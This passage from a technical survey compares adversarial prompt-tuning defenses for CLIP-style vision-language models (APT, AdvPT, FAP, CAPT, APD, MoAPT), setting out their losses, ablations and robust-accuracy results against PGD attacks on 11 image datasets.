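Of the three strategies, only the constant one allows caching. Its attack depends on nothing that changes in training, so the defender can compute each adversarial image once and reuse its embedding, as AdvPT does. The ablation suggests that a prompt trained on a cached set will defend poorly against an informed attacker. It does not test AdvPT directly, because AdvPT's stored images come from an attack that uses no text, on a standard encoder. But both sets of images stay fixed while the boundaries move, and there is no evident reason in either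 design why AdvPT would avoid the problem. The defender could compromise by refreshing the cache every few passes, though neither group reports trying this.

Altering the prompt during the attack brings little benefit. With a small α′, the results are almost identical to those of on-the-fly attacks. With α′ = 0.1, robust accuracy falls by 2.2 points for shared vectors, while clean accuracy rises by about the same amount. This is probably because the attack then targets a prompt that the classifier does not use, which produces weaker adversarial images. Since this strategy also runs the text encoder more often, Li and colleagues use on-the-fly attacks by default.

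### Comparison with prompts trained on clean images

A learned prompt can outperform a hand-written one simply because it has seen images from the dataset. To find out what the adversarial images contribute, one has to compare it with a prompt trained in the same way on unaltered images, as in CoOp. Li and colleagues report the difference between the two for each of the 11 datasets, with 16 shared vectors and 16 images per class. Averaging these differences gives +6.9 points of robust accuracy and −3.8 points of clean accuracy for the adversarial prompts. Subtracting them from the on-the-fly results gives approximate values for the clean-trained prompts:

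| Text prompt | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 33.0% | 10.3% |
| Learned from clean images | about 54.9% | about 13.3% |
| Learned from constant attacks | 44.4% | 12.3% |
| Learned from on-the-fly attacks | 51.1% | 20.2% |

About 3 of the 9.9 points of robustness that APT gains over hand-written prompts therefore require no adversarial images. The other 7 come from training on attacks generated on the fly. All of the improvement in clean accuracy comes from fitting the prompt to the dataset, and adversarial training reverses part of it.

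Prompts trained on constant attacks score one point lower than clean-trained prompts under attack and ten points lower on unaltered images. The one-point difference is too small to support a firm conclusion, but nothing in the table suggests that training on constant attacks is better than training on clean images.

The effect of adversarial training varies widely between datasets. On EuroSAT, which consists of satellite photos, it raises robust accuracy by 16.8 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.4. On Flowers102, it raises robust accuracy by 11.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.3. These two datasets account for more than a third of the total gain. On FGVC Aircraft, Food101 and Stanford Cars, clean accuracy falls by more than robust accuracy rises. On Stanford Cars, for example, robust accuracy rises by 4.9 points and clean accuracy falls by 7.9. All three datasets require fine distinctions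 between similar classes.

Zhang and colleagues made the same comparison for AdvPT on eight datasets. AdvPT was far more robust than CoOp and slightly less accurate on unaltered images, though it lost less accuracy on the larger ViT-L/14. This result looks more favorable to stored images than the constant strategy's result does, probably because they did not aim their PGD test at the new boundaries.

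The results also show that a prompt learns a lot from the dataset alone. AdvPT never trains on an unaltered image, yet with ViT-B/16 it had higher clean accuracy than hand-written prompts on seven of the eight datasets. On the flowers dataset, clean accuracy rose from 71.4% to 87.6%.

### Shared or separate vectors, and how many

APT also has to fix the size of the prompt, which depends on whether the classes share their vectors and on the number of vectors M. Li and colleagues varied M with 16 images per class and ε = 4/255:

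| Vectors per prompt | Robust: shared | Robust: separate | Clean: shared | Clean: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.75% | 20.77% | 43.63% | 53.77% |
| 4 | 18.59% | 20.53% | 48.09% | 54.07% |
| 8 | 19.65% | 20.52% | 50.19% | 54.21% |
| 16 | 20.19% | 20.68% | 51.06% | 54.21% |

A prompt shared by all classes improves steadily as it gets longer, though by less each time, while separate prompts for each class hardly change. Li and colleagues attribute this to the number of trainable values. Even at one vector per class, separate prompts have more vectors in total than a shared prompt of length 16 if the dataset has more than 16 classes, as ten of the eleven do. In AdvPT, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of vectors from 1 to 50 and found no sign that it limited performance, but they tested this only on the Pets dataset.

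Whether shared or separate vectors work better depends on the dataset as well as the amount of data. Separate vectors worked better on Flowers102 with every amount of training data, and shared vectors worked better on ImageNet. With 16 images per class and M = 4, shared vectors reached 12.3% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 10.3% for the hand-written prompt and 9.5% for separate vectors. A defender can also put shared vectors in front of any new class name, whereas separate vectors exist only for the classes in the training set.

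The position of the class name barely affects robust accuracy, which stayed between 20.0% and 20.2% whether the name came at the start, in the middle or at the end of a shared prompt.

### Results on 11 datasets

APT's main experiment uses ImageNet and datasets of everyday objects, pets, cars, flowers, food, aircraft, scenes, textures, satellite photos and human actions. Every method compared uses the same frozen image encoder, a ViT-B/32 already trained with TeCoA. Li and colleagues trained with 1, 4 or 16 images per class or with all the training data (again 100 images per class for ImageNet). They then attacked the full test sets with PGD, generating the attacks with the same prompt that the classifier used.

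The table adds clean accuracy and the intermediate amounts of data to the robust accuracies given earlier. The column headings give the number of training images per class, and the figures are averages over the 11 datasets, in percent, with ε = 4/255 for the attack. The learned text prompts have 16 vectors:

| Method | Clean: 1 | Clean: 4 | Clean: 16 | Clean: all | Robust: 1 | Robust: 4 | Robust: 16 | Robust: all |
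|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts (no training) | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Visual prompt (pixels) | 32.2 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 34.4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 13.1 |
| Adversarially trained linear layer | 19.2 | 32.4 | 51.5 | 54.9 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 22.9 | 27.5 |
| APT, shared vectors | 33.1 | 41.8 | 51.1 | 54.9 | 11.4 | 15.2 | 20.2 | 24.8 |
| APT, separate vectors | 28.1 | 41.9 | 54.2 | 59.4 | 8.1 | 14.4 | 20.7 | 27.0 |

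With all the training data, separate vectors raise clean accuracy by 26.4 points over hand-written prompts and robust accuracy by 16.7 points. Part of the robust gain follows from the clean gain, because an image has to be classified correctly before that answer can survive an attack. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy partly separates the two effects. About 31% of correct answers survive the attack with hand-written prompts, and about 45% survive with either kind of APT prompt. So APT prompts make correct answers harder to overturn, but the attack still overturns more than half of them.

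With all the data, separate vectors have 4.5 points more clean accuracy than the linear layer and only half a point less robust accuracy. This supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that with plenty of data APT offers a much better trade-off than the linear layer, with comparable robustness and considerably higher clean accuracy. The conclusion does not hold for shared vectors, which with 16 images per class or more have no advantage in clean accuracy over the linear layer and nearly 3 points less robust accuracy. With 1 or 4 images per class, however, shared vectors beat the linear layer on both measures.

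At the smaller budget of ε = 1/255, the pattern is similar but accuracy is higher. Hand-written prompts reach 45.2% clean and 32.1% robust accuracy. With all the training data, shared vectors reach 70.9% and 54.3%, separate vectors 73.5% and 57.1%, and the linear layer 71.1% and 56.9%. The method also works with a different type of image encoder, a ResNet50, where shared vectors trained on 16 images per class raise robust accuracy from 22.4% to 38.3% at ε = 1/255.

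The improvement is smallest on ImageNet, where shared vectors with 16 images per class add 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 1.9 points of robust accuracy at ε = 4/255. Li and colleagues expected a small gain there because TeCoA had already trained the encoder on ImageNet to match the hand-written prompt. Most of the average gain therefore comes from fitting the prompt to datasets that the encoder's adversarial fine-tuning did not cover.

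Chen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the basic result when they reran APT on the same 11 datasets as a baseline for their own method, partly with APT's code. They trained on a subset of each dataset's classes, with 16 images per class, and tested on the same classes. Compared with the untuned encoder, the learned prompt raised robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 from 14.6% to 27.4% and clean accuracy from 44.5% to 58.6%. Both accuracies are higher than in the original experiment, which had more classes to confuse. On the classes left out of training, the prompt lowered robust accuracy.

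### Is one word enough?

The "word" in the title of the APT paper, *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, is a single trained vector in a shared prompt (M = 1). Li and colleagues report in the abstract that it improves clean accuracy by 13 points and robust accuracy by 8.5 points over hand-written prompts, on average at ε = 4/255. The abstract does not state how much training data was used.

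The ablation on prompt length supports the paper's title as a statement about prompt size. With 16 images per class, one shared vector reaches 43.6% clean and 16.8% robust accuracy, which is 10.7 and 6.4 points above hand-written prompts. One vector provides about two thirds of the robustness that 16 vectors provide in the same setting. The headline figures are higher, presumably because they come from more data, most likely the full training sets.

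One image per class is not always enough training for robustness. Li and colleagues describe it as enough for a considerable boost, and at ε = 1/255, 16 shared vectors trained this way add 6.1 points of clean accuracy and 3.0 points of robust accuracy. At ε = 4/255, they add only 0.1 and 1.1 points, and separate vectors do worse than hand-written prompts on both measures. Chen and colleagues found a similarly small gain in their one-image test at ε = 4/255. Their own method beat APT by 0.9 points of robust accuracy and the untuned encoder by 1.9, so APT improved on the untuned encoder by about one point.

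The largest gains reported in the abstract, 26.4 points in clean accuracy and 16.7 in robust accuracy, come from learning a separate 16-vector prompt for each class, using all the training data. On ImageNet, this requires 16,000 learned vectors.

### What the learned vectors mean

Both groups tried to interpret their prompts by finding the vocabulary entry closest to each learned vector in Euclidean distance. For the one-vector prompts, Li and colleagues obtained "wannabe" for flowers, "fires" for cars, "instyle" for pets and "strategic" for aircraft. Other datasets produced fragments such as "capsul" and "thood", and food produced a pair of brackets. The longer prompts are no clearer. The closest entries for the 16 ImageNet vectors include "optimizing", "daisies" and "artillery", and those for the texture vectors include "popefrancis".

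These words are weak evidence of what the learned vectors mean, because a search for the nearest entry always returns something, however far away it is. Even a word that seems to fit, such as "strategic" for aircraft, may be a coincidence. In Li and colleagues' examples, the distances range from 0.67 to 2.21, with "popefrancis" the most distant, and they acknowledge that there is no established threshold for how close a neighbor must be to count as an interpretation. The search also treats each vector separately, whereas the text encoder processes the whole prompt at once.

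Zhang and colleagues found similarly odd neighbors for AdvPT, including "pancreatic" for food and "telly" for ImageNet. They suggest that these words match the "non-robust features" in adversarial images, which are patterns that a model relies on but people do not notice. Li and colleagues speculate that APT may have learned something beyond human vocabulary. The word lists do not favor either idea. Zhou and colleagues also had difficulty interpreting CoOp's vectors, which they trained on clean images, so strange neighbors are not a sign of adversarial training. Strange text does not protect a model by itself either, since random letters gave the lowest robust accuracy in the six-prompt experiment.

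A more informative test would replace each learned vector with its nearest vocabulary entry and measure robust accuracy again. If most of the gain remained, the words would capture something about how the prompt works. Neither group reports this test. The lists do show that training did not produce a readable description of the dataset, such as "a type of flower". A defender therefore cannot check a learned prompt by reading it and has to measure how it performs under attack.

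## What do visual prompts and joint prompts add?

APT can change only the boundaries between classes, and its results suggested that better boundaries alone would add little more robustness. A much larger improvement would require changing the image embeddings, which a visual prompt can do while the encoder's weights stay frozen.

### A trainable border of pixels

Aochuan Chen, Lorenz and colleagues trained a pixel prompt against attacks in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), and later papers call the method adversarial visual prompting (AVP). The pattern v is typically a border around the image, and the class texts remain hand-written. As Yang and colleagues describe it, AVP minimizes the losses on clean and adversarial images together:

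$$\min_{v}\ \sum_{i}\Big[L(x_i+v,\,y_i)+L(x_i+\delta_i+v,\,y_i)\Big]$$

The first loss is meant to protect clean accuracy. In this description, the attack computes δ without the border, so the training images fool the unprompted model. Text prompts lost most of their gain when Li and colleagues trained them on attacks computed without the current prompt, and AVP may have the same problem.

The gains are small, as in the earlier comparison with APT at ε = 4/255. With hand-written texts and a TeCoA ViT-B/32, the border raises average robust accuracy at ε = 1/255 from 32.1% to 33.6% when trained on 16 images per class, and to 39.0% when trained on all the data. When Li and colleagues added a pixel prompt to APT, robust accuracy rose from 24.8% to 25.3%. A variant of AVP with a separate border for each class had worked well for a small network on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, but Yang and colleagues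 report that it generalized poorly to CLIP.

The border acts only at the input, so the defender has no further influence on what the encoder does with it. This is a more likely explanation for the weak results than a lack of trainable values. A border 30 pixels wide, the size used in one of the comparisons below, covers 46% of a 224 by 224 image and has about 70,000 trainable values, more than eight times as many as a shared text prompt with 16 vectors.

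### Tokens inside the image encoder

Besides the patch vectors, a vision transformer processes a class token, which collects information from the patches and ends up as the image embedding. Visual tokens join the same sequence. With P_v for the visual tokens, c for the class token and e₁ to e_M for the patches, the input becomes

$$\{c,\ P_v,\ e_1(x),\ \dots,\ e_M(x)\}.$$

At each layer, every vector can use information from all the others. Visual tokens can therefore affect how the encoder combines the patches without changing any pixel or weight.

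In deep prompting, the defender trains a separate set of prompt tokens for each of the first J layers. Each set replaces the previous layer's outputs at the prompt positions. After layer J, the remaining layers process the last set like any other tokens. The same procedure works for the text encoder because it is also a transformer.

Robust accuracy depends heavily on how many layers receive prompts. In *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, going from 2 prompted layers to 12 raised robust accuracy on one dataset from 19.0% to 57.3%, and clean accuracy from 71.6% to 84.0%. Going from 2 tokens per layer to 12 raised robust accuracy only from 56.9% to 61.8%. (The paper labels the dataset Stanford Cars, but the values fit its results for Flowers102 much better.) In tests over 11 datasets in *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (Luo, Wang and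 colleagues, 2024), joint prompts reached 37.8% robust accuracy with 3 prompted layers and 48.4% with 12. Longer prompts also helped, up to 16 tokens per layer, but 32 tokens did slightly worse.

### FAP: linked prompts and a new loss

FAP (few-shot adversarial prompt learning), the method from the *Few-Shot* paper, trains deep prompts in both encoders, with two tokens in each of the first nine layers. It uses a standard ViT-B/32 with no adversarial fine-tuning. FAP differs from earlier joint prompts in how it links the two sets of tokens and in its loss.

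#### The link

FAP computes the text tokens from the visual ones with a trained linear projection h:

$$P_t=h(P_v)$$

The method builds on MaPLe, a joint prompt for clean images that derives the visual tokens from the text tokens. This direction was unstable in adversarial training. On some datasets, the part of the loss that compares clean and adversarial predictions fell to zero early, while the loss on clean images stayed high. The prompt had made the two predictions identical without making them correct. It could do this, for example, by making all the class texts alike, since no perturbation can then change their ranking. The method instead derives the text tokens from the visual ones, which restricts the text tokens and, according to the paper, prevents this failure.

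#### The loss

Let p(x) be the class probabilities for an image, and f(x) its embedding, both with the prompts in place. FAP minimizes

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\Big[1+\cos\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x),\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

The cross-entropy term CE trains the model to classify the clean image correctly. The KL divergence, weighted by λ, measures how far the prediction for the adversarial image is from the prediction for the clean one. This design comes from TRADES, an adversarial training method for ordinary classifiers. Only the cross-entropy term uses the label, so the model learns the right answer from the clean image and learns to give the same answer for the adversarial one.

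The new factor, in square brackets, is 2 when the clean and adversarial embeddings point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 0 when they are opposite. Minimizing the product therefore pushes the two embeddings apart while pulling the two predictions together.

Separating clean and adversarial embeddings need not reduce robustness because, as the robustness condition showed, movement parallel to the boundaries between classes does no harm. According to the paper, without this separation the prompts reduce the loss through a shortcut. With these prompts, the training attack barely changes the embeddings, and the model learns little from such weak examples. The evidence is a plot of embeddings from one Caltech101 class, in which some adversarial embeddings lie very close to clean ones unless the loss includes the factor.

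Embeddings have less room to move harmlessly when there are many classes. This encoder's embeddings have 512 dimensions, and ImageNet's 1,000 class texts normally leave no direction parallel to every boundary. The product form also limits the separation, because its effect shrinks as the two predictions become more similar.

One training step works as follows:

1. Compute the text tokens from the visual tokens.
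2. Take two PGD steps of size 1/255, within ε = 1/255, to maximize the KL divergence between the clean and adversarial predictions.
3. Compute the full loss, and update the visual tokens and the projection.

#### Which part does the work?

The paper tests the changes separately, with 16 images per class. These are average accuracies on the classes used for training:

| Joint prompt | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
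|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image link, cross-entropy on adversarial images | 58.0% | 30.7% |
| Image-to-text link, cross-entropy on adversarial images | 58.0% | 30.1% |
| Text-to-image link, FAP's loss | 64.8% | 35.3% |
| Image-to-text link, FAP's loss without the cosine factor | 71.2% | 37.7% |
| Image-to-text link, FAP's full loss | 70.6% | 39.2% |

Changing the direction of the link does nothing on its own but adds about four points of robust accuracy when used with FAP's loss. The cosine factor adds 1.5 points, a small gain given that FAP's robust accuracy in this setting has a standard deviation of 2.2 points over three runs. Replacing the cosine with a squared difference lowers robust accuracy to 20.3%, so rewarding separation can also reduce robustness.

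The link between text and visual tokens may not be necessary. Training both with the same loss but no link gives 39.0% robust accuracy, compared with 38.1% for FAP in the main results, and almost the same clean accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the loss, particularly from training on clean and adversarial images together.

#### Few-shot results

The main few-shot experiment covers 11 datasets, with a standard ViT-B/32, ε = 1/255 and a 100-step PGD attack that uses the learned prompts. Hand-written prompts have 61.9% clean and 4.3% robust accuracy on this encoder. The columns give the number of training images per class, and the figures are percentages:

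| Method | Clean: 1 | Clean: 4 | Clean: 16 | Robust: 1 | Robust: 4 | Robust: 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 52.0 | 56.4 | 60.7 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Visual prompt (border and 5 input tokens) | 32.8 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 14.0 | 13.1 | 14.3 |
| Joint prompt, no link | 28.5 | 46.7 | 58.6 | 9.0 | 18.8 | 30.8 |
| Joint prompt, text-to-image link | 28.2 | 44.1 | 64.2 | 8.6 | 18.1 | 33.0 |
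| FAP | 35.4 | 53.4 | 65.3 | 7.9 | 19.6 | 34.6 |

With 16 images per class, FAP has about eight times the robust accuracy of the undefended model and higher clean accuracy. With one image per class, it gains 3.6 points of robust accuracy but loses 26.5 points of clean accuracy.

FAP beats the older joint prompt with the text-to-image link by 1.6 points of robust accuracy and 1.1 points of clean accuracy. Much of this lead comes from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, where FAP reaches 81.7% clean accuracy and the older prompt reaches 55.0%, with large differences between runs. Without EuroSAT, FAP's robust lead shrinks to 1.1 points, and its clean accuracy is 1.5 points lower than the older prompt's. FAP's loss seems to help mainly by preventing failed training runs. The paper describes such failures on DTD, a dataset of textures, where a prompt trained only on adversarial images sometimes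 stopped improving almost at once. Training the prompt on clean images first solved the problem, and the clean term in FAP's loss has the same effect in a single stage.

Failed runs also lower the visual prompt's averages in this table. With 16 images per class, its clean accuracy is about 1% on both Food101 and UCF101, which is no better than guessing, since each dataset has 101 classes. The averages therefore reflect this training setup more than visual prompts in general.

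### Text, visual and joint prompts at equal data and ε

Luo and colleagues provide a better comparison. They trained text, visual and joint prompts on the same standard ViT-B/16, with 16 images per class, 16 tokens per prompt and 50 passes through the data. All the attacks had ε = 1/255, with two PGD steps in training and 100 in testing. The first three prompts in the table minimize cross-entropy on adversarial images, as APT does:

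| Prompt | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text, input layer only | 74.4% | 3.9% |
| Visual tokens in 12 layers | 73.6% | 39.7% |
| Joint, 12 layers in each encoder | 71.0% | 43.8% |
| Joint, with FAP's method | 75.3% | 45.3% |

The visual tokens provide nearly all the robustness. They enter at more layers than the text prompt, which enters only at the input, but this difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points. On this encoder, the text prompt provides hardly any protection, even though it fits the datasets well enough for high clean accuracy.

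Adding text tokens to the visual ones gains another 4.1 points. Text does little alone, but the earlier example with angles suggests why it helps here. In that example, better texts helped only once the encoder limited how far the attack could shift the embeddings. Visual tokens may limit the shift in the same way, which would let the text prompt improve the result. The gain varies widely between datasets, from 0.5 points on ImageNet to 12.3 points on Stanford Cars.

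The joint prompt's clean accuracy is lower than that of visual tokens alone only because of EuroSAT, where it scores 36.0% compared with 72.4%. Over the other ten datasets, the joint prompt is slightly more accurate. With FAP's method, clean accuracy on EuroSAT is 85.8%. FAP's own experiments, on a different encoder, also show the joint prompt failing on EuroSAT and FAP's method fixing the problem.

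Luo and colleagues report much higher robust accuracy with the larger ViT-L/14: 38.0% for text prompts, 48.5% for visual prompts and 69.2% for joint prompts. These figures need more caution because, for the joint prompt, accuracy under the white-box PGD attack was only 3.5 points lower than under a transfer attack, compared with 16 points lower on ViT-B/16. An attacker with full access to the model should usually do much better than one without it, and gradient masking is a possible cause when that doesn't happen. AutoAttack could help show whether it happened here, but Luo and colleagues ran it only on ViT-B/16.

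### Which clean prediction should the adversarial one match?

FAP trains the prompts so that the model's prediction for an adversarial image matches its prediction for the clean image. The clean prediction also depends on these prompts, which may overfit when there are few training images and make it a worse target. Two later methods change the target.

#### CAPT: the frozen model as a second target

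CAPT (consistency-guided adversarial prompt tuning), by Yang and colleagues, adds the original CLIP, without learned prompts, as a second target. The idea is that the frozen model, which has not seen the small training set, cannot have overfitted to it. With p₀(x) for the frozen model's prediction, the loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\lambda\Big[(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x+\delta),p(x)\big)+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x+\delta),p_0(x)\big)\Big].$$

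The prompts are deep text and visual tokens with no link between them, 16 per layer in the first nine layers, and λ is 100. The weight α divides the attention between the two targets for each image. Yang and colleagues intend it to depend on how reliable each model's clean prediction is, and define it from the two cross-entropy losses:

$$\alpha=\frac{e^{\mathrm{CE}(p_0(x),y)}}{e^{\mathrm{CE}(p_0(x),y)}+e^{\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y)}}$$

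As printed, this formula does the reverse. In probabilities, α is the tuned model's probability for the true class divided by the sum of both models' probabilities for it. If the tuned model gives the true class 90% and the frozen model gives it 10%, then α is 0.9, and the frozen model, which is wrong, gets 90% of the weight. This could be an error in the formula. The ablation doesn't resolve the question because it doesn't compare the adaptive weight with a fixed one.

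The ablation does compare the terms of the loss, on Stanford Cars with 16 images per class:

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on adversarial images (as in APT) | 44.4% | 36.7% |
| Cross-entropy on clean images | 75.0% | 8.5% |
| Clean cross-entropy and match to the tuned model | 73.9% | 33.2% |
| Clean cross-entropy and match to the frozen model | 75.7% | 29.4% |
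| All three terms (CAPT) | 76.1% | 35.7% |

Training on adversarial images alone gives the highest robust accuracy, by one point, but lowers clean accuracy by almost 32 points. The frozen model alone is a worse target than the tuned model alone, but adding it to the tuned model improves both clean and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues do not give ε for this test, and the accuracies match neither of their main tables, so the differences between rows are more informative than the accuracies themselves.

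The main experiments use TeCoA ViT-B/32 encoders and PGD attacks. These are averages over 11 datasets with 16 images per class:

| Method | Clean, ε = 1/255 | Robust, ε = 1/255 | Clean, ε = 4/255 | Robust, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 45.2% | 32.1% | 33.0% | 10.3% |
| Pixel border (AVP) | 45.7% | 33.6% | 32.7% | 11.3% |
| APT, shared vectors | 66.5% | 49.0% | 51.1% | 20.2% |
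| CAPT | 72.9% | 52.7% | 69.1% | 38.2% |

At ε = 1/255, CAPT is 3.7 points more robust than APT. With one image per class it is 2.5 points less robust, and on ImageNet it is still behind APT with 16 images per class. At ε = 4/255, it leads by 18 points with 16 images per class and is ahead at every amount of data.

Defenses don't usually gain so much more at the larger budget. Moving from ε = 1/255 to 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by 15.4 points for APT but only 3.8 for CAPT. One possible explanation is that adversarial fine-tuning at the larger budget suppresses useful image features, and that visual tokens can restore some of them but text prompts cannot. But Yang and colleagues tested robustness only with PGD, and a result this large should be replicated and tested with a stronger attack.

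On ImageNet, with 16 images per class and ε = 4/255, APT reaches 12.3% robust accuracy, CAPT without the frozen model reaches 18.5%, and full CAPT reaches 21.7%. About two thirds of CAPT's gain over APT therefore comes from the joint prompts and the two-part loss, both of which FAP also uses, and the rest comes from the frozen target.

#### Adversarial prompt distillation: a teacher that also learns

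Luo and colleagues use a separate model as the target. Their method, adversarial prompt distillation (APD), trains two copies of the same standard CLIP, each with its own joint prompt. One copy is the teacher T, which sees only clean images, and the other is the student S, which sees only adversarial ones. With T(x) and S(x + δ) for their predicted class probabilities, the two sets of prompts minimize different losses:

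$$\text{student:}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S(x+\delta),\,T(x)\big)$$

$$\text{teacher:}\quad \mathrm{CE}\big(T(x),y\big)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x),\,S(x+\delta)\big)$$

In each training iteration, PGD attacks the student by maximizing its cross-entropy loss, and one gradient step then updates both sets of prompts. The student's training loss contains no label, so the student learns the right answer from the teacher's probabilities, which also carry information about the other classes, such as how similar a cat looks to a dog. After training, the defender uses the student as the classifier.

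The β term pulls the teacher's predictions towards ones the student can match. Without it, a teacher that learns only from clean images may become more confident than any student under attack could be. If β is too large, however, the labels have too little influence on the teacher, and its predictions are no longer useful targets. Robust accuracy peaks at β = 0.2, while clean accuracy falls gradually as β rises, and values above 0.4 hurt both.

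On ViT-B/16, in the same setting as the comparison of prompt types, distillation has these effects:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Joint prompt, cross-entropy on adversarial images | 71.0% | 43.8% |
| Joint prompt, FAP's method | 75.3% | 45.3% |
| APD with a teacher trained beforehand and then fixed | 75.7% | 46.1% |
| APD with both trained together | 75.7% | 48.4% |

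With a fixed teacher, APD is only 0.9 points more robust than FAP. Training the teacher and student together adds another 2.3 points. EuroSAT again has a large influence on the average, since APD's robust accuracy there is 13.7 points above FAP's. Without that dataset, APD's average lead falls from 3.1 to 2.1 points. FAP remains ahead on Stanford Cars.

The teacher does not have to be robust, although earlier work on distilling robust models relied on robust teachers. But distillation cannot make up for a weak type of prompt. It raises robust accuracy by 4.6 points with joint prompts, 2.6 with visual tokens alone, and 0.3 with text alone. Training with distillation also takes more compute, since each step has to run and update a second set of prompts.

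### Several text prompts, weighted by the image

Unlike the joint prompts, MoAPT has no visual tokens. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning*, where the method is called AMPT, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train several text prompts and weight each one according to the image. They argue that a single prompt cannot fit all the ways attacks move image embeddings.

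The first experiment, on five datasets, compared using more prompts with using longer ones, keeping the number of trainable values the same. Two prompts with 16 vectors each were 3.9 points more robust than one prompt with 32, and four prompts with 16 vectors each were 4.3 points more robust than one with 64. Clean accuracy was also higher, by 4.6 and 6.4 points respectively.

MoAPT combines Q such prompts in three steps:

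1. The text encoder ψ computes an embedding of each class j with each prompt q. These embeddings do not depend on the image, so the model can compute them in advance.
2. A small network g with two layers, called the router, takes the image embedding f(x) and computes one weight per prompt: $r(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(g(f(x))/\tau_r\big)$. A smaller τ_r makes the weights more unequal.
3. The text embedding for class j is the weighted sum $w_j(x)=\sum_{q=1}^{Q} r_q(x)\,\psi(t_j^{(q)})$. CLIP's usual rule then compares it with the image embedding.

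Training minimizes cross-entropy on adversarial images, as in APT, and updates the router along with the prompts. The attacker knows both and computes gradients through the router. The default is eight prompts with 16 vectors each, or three prompts on the datasets with the most classes.

MoAPT's texts depend on the image embedding, so the boundaries between classes can curve. This removes the limit that flat boundaries place on an ordinary text prompt. Conflicting images still limit MoAPT, because the router gives identical embeddings identical weights.

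Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of the router. It shows that suitable weights lower the weighted average of the errors that the prompts make separately. The theorem does not directly apply to the classifier, which averages text embeddings rather than errors and makes one prediction from the result.

The experiments use a TeCoA ViT-B/32 and PGD at ε = 4/255. With 16 images per class and shared vectors, average robust accuracy is 20.9% for MoAPT and 20.3% for APT. With all the data, the reported averages are 25.9% and 23.7%, but more than half of that gain comes from EuroSAT, where APT's figure looks wrong. The table lists APT's accuracy there as 24.5% under PGD and 29.8% under AutoAttack, which should be the stronger attack. Li and colleagues' original average for APT, 24.8%, would fit a EuroSAT result of around 37%, so the true gain is probably about one point. With separate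 vectors for each class, the gain is only 0.3 points, and clean accuracy falls by one point.

The effect looks larger in the ablation. On Caltech101 with 16 images per class, robust accuracy is 56.8% with one prompt, 59.2% with several equally weighted prompts and 60.1% with the router. Adding prompts helps up to about eight, though three already give most of the gain. In the main results, however, the full method reaches only 57.7% on the same dataset and amount of data. The ablation may mix two kinds of prompt. Zhao and colleagues state that it uses separate vectors for each class, but its one-prompt baseline has exactly the same accuracies as APT with shared vectors.

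### Why these papers do not add up to a ranking

Each of these papers reports that its method beats the ones before it, and it is tempting to line up their headline figures. With 16 images per class, the settings behind those figures are:

| | FAP | APD | CAPT | MoAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | standard ViT-B/32 | standard ViT-B/16 | TeCoA ViT-B/32 | TeCoA ViT-B/32 |
| Budget ε | 1/255 | 1/255 | 1/255 | 4/255 |
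| Prompted layers | first 9, both encoders | 12, both encoders | first 9, both encoders | text input only |
| Tokens per layer | 2 | 16 | 16 | 8 prompts of 16 |
| Passes through most datasets | 10 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Average robust accuracy | 34.6% | 48.4% | 52.7% | 20.9% |

FAP's robust accuracy depends heavily on the settings. It is 34.6% in the original paper and 45.3% when Luo and colleagues run it. Both evaluations use the same 11 datasets, number of images, ε and 100-step attack, but they differ in the encoder, the prompt size and the length of training. The 10.7-point gap is over twice as large as any difference between the joint prompts in Luo and colleagues' comparison.

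The choice between a standard and a TeCoA encoder has an even larger effect. A text prompt trained with APT's loss on 16 images per class has 6.4% robust accuracy at ε = 1/255 on a standard ViT-B/32 and 49.0% on a TeCoA one. CAPT's 52.7% is therefore largely due to its encoder and isn't evidence that CAPT is better than APD.

Methods can be compared only if one group has tested them in the same setting, and no group has done this for several of the interesting pairs. Yang and colleagues compare CAPT with a pixel border, a text prompt and a linear layer, but not with FAP or any other deep joint prompt. Zhao and colleagues leave out FAP and APD because MoAPT could be combined with them, but do not test such a combination.

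## Does the defense need an encoder that is already robust?

Two groups disagree about whether a learned text prompt can protect CLIP as OpenAI released it. Zhang and colleagues report that AdvPT raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet images from 6.6% to 19.9% on a standard ViT-B/16. Li and colleagues found that APT did no better than hand-written prompts on a standard encoder, and that training sometimes collapsed. They also report that neither a pixel border nor a trained linear layer effectively protected such an encoder. Differences in what the attacker knows explain most of the disagreement.

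### AdvPT's results on standard encoders

Zhang and colleagues' attacker has the weights of both encoders but does not know that the defender has tuned the prompt. They used three attacks:

- PGD, with 40 steps at ε = 16/255, pushes the image embedding away from its clean position and ignores the class texts.
- RAP (reverse adversarial perturbation) is a transfer attack. It computes the adversarial images on an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier and uses nothing from CLIP.
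- AutoAttack lowers the match between the image and the text of its true class.

Each cell in the table for PGD and RAP shows accuracy in percent, first with hand-written prompts and then with AdvPT. The ImageNet figures come from 1,000 test images, one per class.

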